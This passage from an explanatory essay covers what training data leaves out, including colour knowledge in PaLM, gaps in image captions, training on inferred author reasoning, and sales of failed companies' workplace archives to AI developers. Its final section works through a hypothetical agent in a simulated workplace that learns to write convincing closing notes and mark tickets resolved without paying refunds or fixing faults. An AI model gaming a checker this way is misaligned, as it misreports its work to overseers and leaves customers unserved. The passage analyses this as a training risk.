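| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Liu and colleagues looked at ten of the remaining wrong answers from the largest PaLM model and found only one clear mistake, involving a red picnic basket. Most of the others came from ambiguous questions or from the way the dataset was made.

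Across all objects, the larger PaLM models agreed more with people and slightly less with the word counts. This is good evidence for the optimistic view that a large enough model can learn what objects are like despite the habits of the people who wrote its training text. Somewhere in a huge corpus, a children's book or an encyclopaedia states that bananas are yellow. A larger model may be better at using such rare statements, or at learning that people who write "green banana" usually have a reason to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only colour words next to the object's name, and that the models may have memorised longer passages that gave the answer.

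The result also depended on whether the prompt included solved examples. Without them, the largest PaLM model was right 53.0% of the time instead of 80.8%. The examples can't have taught it the colours of the other objects, so it must already have had most of the information. They probably made it clear that the question was about the usual colour. A model can therefore have learned the facts behind a text and still, by default, give less accurate answers than it could.

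### Missing information in image captions

Kamath and colleagues studied a case where larger models helped much less. Vision-language models learn from images paired with captions, and people write captions for readers who can see the picture. Someone posting a photograph from a stadium may write "at the game today!" but is unlikely to count the 37 people in it. The researchers expected captions to leave out where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after.

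They searched for relevant words in LAION, a collection of about 2 billion captioned images from the web, then checked samples by hand. By their estimate, only 0.1% of captions really described a spatial relation, 0.1% described something absent, 0.2% described an order of events and 1.7% gave a count. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2% of captions.

The researchers then tested 32 models of varying size and amount of training data, all versions of OpenCLIP, an open model that matches images with captions. More computing power didn't help with spatial relations or the order of events, and helped very little with negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help, which suggests that people leave out the same things in many languages.

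The study's title overstates these results. In LLaVA-1.5, another family of models, going from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters raised the score on spatial relations from 37.6% to 61.7%. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, scored 97.6% on spatial relations and 97.0% on the order of events, but only 64.7% on negation. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training data, so we can't tell whether it learned these skills from ordinary captions or from data collected for the purpose. The study is strong evidence that making one kind of model larger doesn't close the gaps, but it doesn't show that the same is true of all models.

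Changing the instructions given to caption writers had a much clearer effect. Kamath and colleagues asked annotators to describe 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from the existing datasets COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of information. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

| Instructions | Counts | Spatial relations | Order of events | Negation |
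|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 23 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| PixMo | 43 | 21 | 1 | 12 |
| Kamath and colleagues | 39 | 14 | 44 | 52 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions specified counts and positions, and the resulting data mostly contained only those. COCO told its annotators not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture, and they rarely did. Similarly, payment rules in British and Dutch general practice determined whose blood pressure readings doctors recorded. An analyst who knew COCO's instructions could have predicted what its captions would omit without reading them, which supports the view that developers need to understand the recording process.

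To test whether better data would improve a model, Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. The improvement is small, and the counting examples came from an existing set of questions, not from captions written under the new instructions. The researchers could not afford to collect enough new captions to train a model from scratch, so whether better instructions would lead to a better model remains untested.

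The findings on captions and bananas may not contradict each other. Kamath and colleagues left colour out of their study because a model can learn it piece by piece. Black shoes and a black horse look alike in colour, so a model that learns the colour from one can recognise it in the other. But the scenes described by "before a game" and "before an exam" have almost nothing in common, so learning from one helps a model less with the other. Size seems to help most when the missing information appears elsewhere in the data in a form the model can apply to new cases.

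### Sources that contradict each other

In this respect, the web has a large advantage over a claims database. Every claim comes from a provider that wants to be paid, so many of the errors have the same cause. If a manufacturer's web page exaggerates how reliable its pumps are, a farmer may complain about them on a forum, a mechanic may post instructions for replacing a seal that keeps failing, and a judge may describe the failures in a ruling. These authors have different interests, so their errors are less likely to coincide. Comment sections and personal blogs alone made up 31% of the text that Wettig and colleagues examined before filtering.

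Even official collections contain disagreement. Parliamentary debates include the opposition's case as well as the government's, and court papers include both sides of a dispute. Kandpal and colleagues also included programmers' bug reports, public chat logs and proposals that explain the reasons for changes to a programming language. Computer code is the product of the work rather than a report about it, and a developer can run a program to check whether it does what its documentation describes.

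However, a model trained to predict text can do well by predicting praise on the manufacturer's page and complaints on the forum, without working out who is right. This requires learning how different authors write about the same thing, which is close to what supporters of the third view want developers to model explicitly. The style of a page and its surroundings often reveal who wrote it, whereas an insurance claim gives little sign of how readily a doctor uses a code. But a model can learn how each author writes about the pumps without learning how often the pumps break. And if a hundred websites copy the manufacturer's description, it will appear in the training text far more often than the farmer's complaint, even though the copies add no new evidence.

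A claims database also has some advantages over training text because it covers a known group of people over known dates. Researchers can pull a random sample of charts and estimate how many cases the codes missed, whereas nobody has a list of everything that could have become a web page. Paik and colleagues could check text against reality because almost anyone can report the colour of a carrot, but it would be much harder to find out how often engineers abandon a design, or why.

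Comparing authors who disagree also cannot reveal what none of them write down. An experienced nurse may know which patient to check first without ever explaining how, and a design team may settle a question in a corridor conversation. Manuals, complaints and official reports could all omit the same step, which is one reason developers have tried to infer the thoughts behind published text or to buy the archives of working companies.

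## Training on the work behind the text

A published proof seldom includes the failed attempts that came before it, and the announcement of a completed project rarely mentions the arguments people had while working on it. Developers who want a model to learn from this missing work can have another model guess it from the finished text, buy records people made while working, or have the model do similar work itself and learn from the results.

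### Inferring an author's reasoning

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a text as the compressed result of reasoning that its author left out. Readers of a research paper often work out for themselves why one claim follows from another, and the researchers wanted a language model to do the same with its training text.

An ordinary language model learns how likely each text is. Theirs also learns about a hidden, or latent, thought behind the text:

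chance of a thought and a text together = (chance of the thought) · (chance of the text, given the thought).

Web pages don't include the thinking behind them, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate it. They cut each document into passages of about eight sentences and gave the model each passage along with the three before it. They asked for the background knowledge and reasoning steps that the passage relied on. For example, one web page said little more than that a statistical method required centring the data, and GPT-4o-mini explained what would go wrong if the data weren't centred.

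They then trained a single model on passages and thoughts together. They put the thought before its passage at random half the time, so the model learned to predict text from thoughts, and after it the rest of the time, so the model learned to infer thoughts from text.

The main test used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and 480 million tokens of web pages about mathematics. Every version trained on about 8 billion tokens in total, so most versions saw the same material many times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on competition problems (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice science questions (MMLU-STEM).

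| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion different tokens | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

The jump from 5.7% to 25.4% on MATH overstates what the thoughts contributed, because GPT-4o-mini is much better at mathematics than TinyLlama, and TinyLlama would have learned some of that ability from GPT-4o-mini's writing. Training on the inferred thoughts raised the MATH score only 6 points above training on paraphrases with reasoning steps, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote. But the model trained on inferred thoughts did better than one trained on about 17 times as much original text.

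Keeping each thought with its own passage also helped. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the same thoughts with unrelated passages, as if they were ordinary text, scores fell to 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K.

### Selecting a model's own thoughts

If a stronger model writes all the thoughts, its ability limits what the student can learn from them. Ruan and colleagues therefore had TinyLlama write its own thoughts in a loop:

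1. They trained it on 240 million tokens with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, to get it started.
2. The model proposed four thoughts for each passage in another 1.92 billion tokens of text.
3. A program gave each thought a weight and picked one at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. The researchers trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the passages and the chosen thoughts.
5. The new model proposed the thoughts for the next round.

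The weight in step 3 is

weight = (chance of the thought) · (chance of the passage, given the thought) / (chance that the model proposes this thought for this passage).

Suppose a passage says that 289 and 324 are the consecutive squares that differ by 35. One proposed thought is the calculation that n² and (n + 1)² differ by 2n + 1, so n must be 17. Another is the remark that squares get further apart as they grow. If the three chances are 1%, 60% and 3% for the calculation, its weight is 0.01 × 0.60 / 0.03 = 0.2. If they are 4%, 5% and 10% for the remark, its weight is 0.04 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.02. The program is ten times as likely to keep the calculation, mainly because the calculation makes the passage much easier to predict.

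MATH scores rose for three rounds, or four when the researchers fine-tuned the models on practice problems before testing. The models also beat a version of TinyLlama given the same total amount of training on the raw text alone. Choosing from eight thoughts instead of four improved the results further. Without fine-tuning, GSM8K scores fell over the rounds but stayed above those of models trained on raw text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematics made the models worse at ordinary language.

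### Synthetic long documents

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tried a related method on general web text. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of real text, which a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had expanded in one of three ways:

- It paraphrased each document up to 32 times, and the researchers shuffled the paraphrases.
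- It wrote the same paraphrases, but the researchers joined them to the original to make one long document.
- It wrote up to 32 explanations of how one part of a document led to the next, and the researchers inserted them into the original.

The average document had 1,243 tokens and the average explanation had 424, so adding 32 explanations made a document about twelve times as long. Kim and colleagues measured how well each model predicted unseen real web text. They estimate that a model trained only on real text would need 1.48 times as much of it to match the model trained with shuffled paraphrases, 1.64 times as much to match the one with joined paraphrases, and 1.80 times as much to match the one with explanations.

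Most of this gain doesn't seem to require inferred reasoning. The joined paraphrases contained none and still produced four fifths of the improvement. With longer documents, the model could also train for about five times as many steps before it began to overfit.

Some of the gain may come from knowledge that Llama, the larger model, added when it wrote the text. Kim and colleagues were most concerned about this for the explanations. They found that a student model five times larger benefited even more from the added text, which is evidence against the idea that the text helps only because the student is so much weaker than Llama. However, the larger student still had less than a fifth of Llama's parameters.

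### Reasoning or justification

In both studies, the model writes each thought after seeing the passage it is supposed to lead to, which the original writer couldn't do. For the chemist who wrote up only the tenth catalyst, an inferred thought will probably explain why that catalyst was a sensible choice, but it is unlikely to reconstruct the nine failures. Ruan and colleagues call the thoughts "plausible" and describe them as clean and consistent, which real working often isn't. They judged the thoughts by how well the trained models performed, and a good justification written afterwards could do as well on that measure as the writer's real reasoning.

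In mathematics, it may hardly matter whether the author went through the derivation on the page, because a valid derivation is worth learning either way. The difference between the written reasoning and the real reasoning matters more when people have a reason to hide why they did something. Suppose 1,000 companies announce that they chose a supplier for its quality, but 600 of them really chose the first one to reply. A model that attributes all 1,000 choices to quality can predict the announcements just as well as a model that correctly attributes 600 of them to the first reply.

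Proposing more thoughts would not correct this. As the number of proposals grows, the selected thoughts get closer to those the model already assigns high probability, and TinyLlama first learned those probabilities from GPT-4o-mini. Epidemiologists who face the same problem with diagnosis codes check a sample of the codes against patients' charts. The equivalent here would be to check a sample of thoughts against drafts and messages that people wrote before they knew how the work would turn out.

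### The market in workplace archives

Such drafts and messages are now for sale. When the captioning company cielo24 closed, it sold 13 years of emails, workplace chat messages from Slack, and tickets from the task tracker Jira. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups shut down, arranged the sale. cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to a Forbes article quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

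TechSpot, also citing Forbes, reports that SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that the founders received over $1 million in total. If the total was close to $1 million, the average sale brought them little more than $10,000, and cielo24 was a rare exception.

By October 2026 the number of deals had passed 150, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder received about $25,000 for his crypto start-up's code and expected around $15,000 more for its chats, documents and designs. SimpleClosure hoped to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year, which would require many more sales or much larger ones.

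According to the Chinese news service 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), the AI data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal data of Warmly, a start-up that had just agreed to a takeover. Warmly's founder refused. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes brokers pitching one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million to other companies. These fees are sales pitches, so the companies might receive less.

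The largest reported sale is of data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. A judge approved Google's purchase of the data for $10 million on 17 November, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). Smalley puts the archive at about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, or about 1.7 cents each. *Your Commits Are for Sale* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a November court filing with much higher figures, 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, which would put the price at about 0.4 cents each.

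### What the archives leave out

SimpleClosure advertises its workspace data as coming "from how their teams actually worked", and the claim has some merit. 财联社 gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A ticket records the complaint, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email contains the solution, and the code history shows what they changed. As with prescriptions and diagnosis codes, one entry can expose a mistake in another. The engineers also wrote their Slack messages before they knew the answer, so the messages may include wrong guesses.

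A ticket or a status update is written partly for a manager, which makes it partly an administrative record. Suppose an IT team has to close every ticket within a day, and deals with 100 faults in a month. The engineers fix 30 of them at somebody's desk without a ticket. They open tickets for the other 70 but can't fix 20 of those faults in time, so they close the 20 tickets and open new ones, which they close within a day. The archive will contain 90 tickets, all closed on time, although the team dealt with 100 faults and missed its deadline on 20. A model trained on the team's Slack messages as well might learn about the 20 late repairs, but it would have little chance of learning about the 30 faults that nobody wrote down.

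Slack messages are closer to a patient's chart, because colleagues write them mainly for each other. They also rely on what those colleagues already know. For example, "Same problem as Tuesday, same fix" is clear to someone who was there on Tuesday. Staff who expect a manager or a lawyer to read their messages may also save frank discussion for a phone call.

Selling the archives could make this worse. Newsroom America reports that one person involved in the brokers' pitches told WIRED such sales will become a more common source of company revenue than advertising. If that happens, employees will know that an AI developer may eventually read what they write. Archives from companies that closed before anyone thought of selling such records may be the most candid, because their employees wrote without that expectation.

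Privacy protections remove more of the work from the data. Google agreed to exclude Spirit employees' medical data, drug test results, and safety and disciplinary records, and to accept an independent review of how names and other identifying details are removed. There are good reasons for this, but an airline's safety records may well show some of its most important decisions. Experts told Law360 that removing too much personal information could make the data less useful (*Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns*). For instance, if every name is blanked out, nobody can tell whether the same person requested and approved a repair.

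Futurism also asks whether a model should learn from a company that went out of business. The company's mistakes could be useful if the archive shows they were mistakes, but a model trained only to predict the next message will learn to repeat them.

The obvious way to test the archives' value is to train one model on finished documents and another on the messages and drafts behind them. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review found no company had released a test comparing real workplace data with the alternatives. Ruan and colleagues' experiment comes close, but it used thoughts inferred by a model instead of real messages and drafts. A useful comparison would train a third model on inferred thoughts, because if they worked as well as the real messages, developers would have little reason to buy the archives.

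### Practising in a simulated workplace

Surge AI uses the archives to build "reinforcement-learning gyms", simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks. Like many buyers, it doesn't want the archives mainly as text to imitate. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* gives planning a colleague's birthday celebration as an example task, and cites a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on such gyms. The data company micro1 sells Roots, a mock holding company where agents can practise financial work and manage complicated calendars.

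Through practice, a model can learn to handle a task better than the people whose work was recorded. Suppose a customer has paid twice and wants a refund. In the archive, 70% of such complaints ended with an apology and no refund, so a model trained to imitate the archive will learn to respond that way about 70% of the time. In a gym, which is a simulated workplace, an agent receives the complaint along with email and accounting software, and makes many attempts to resolve it. A checker scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the checker gives points only when the money reaches the customer, the agent can learn to pay refunds reliably even though the employees usually didn't.

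The archive then supplies the setting, and the checker determines what the agent learns. The original company's failure matters less as a result, because the agent needs realistic complaints but doesn't have to copy the replies. Ali Ansari of micro1 told Forbes that realistic noise is necessary for testing models accurately. An archive has plenty of noise, such as half-finished threads and contradictory instructions.

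However, the checker may look only at the paperwork. Suppose it gives points for a ticket marked "resolved" and a polite email to the customer. Let r be the chance that the agent really pays the refund, s the chance that the checker passes an attempt where it did, and f the chance that the checker passes one where it didn't. The agent's chance of a reward is then

f + (s − f) · r,

the same formula as for diagnosis codes. Suppose an agent struggles with the accounting software and manages the refund 60% of the time. With s at 95% and f at 20%, it earns a reward in 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 65% of attempts. Another agent ignores the refund and puts all its effort into a convincing closing note, which raises f to 90%. It earns a reward 90% of the time without ever paying anyone. Training will favour the closing note.

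An agent can raise f by writing better paperwork, whereas a patient can't easily change how readily a hospital assigns a code. The agent is much like a hospital that earns more by recording a complication, and it can make thousands of attempts to find wording that works. The consistency check in the balance-sheet tests had a similar effect on the smaller models, even without further training.

Unlike insurers, builders of simulated workplaces can know exactly what happened. They can check the customer's bank balance instead of the ticket, or run a repaired program to see whether it works. Checking is harder for tasks such as calming an angry client or deciding whether to delay a product, where the checker may have nothing to judge except the agent's messages and reports. If the builders take their standard of success from the archive, for instance by counting every ticket closed within a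 day as good work, the agent will learn to meet the old manager's target, including by closing tickets on faults it hasn't fixed.
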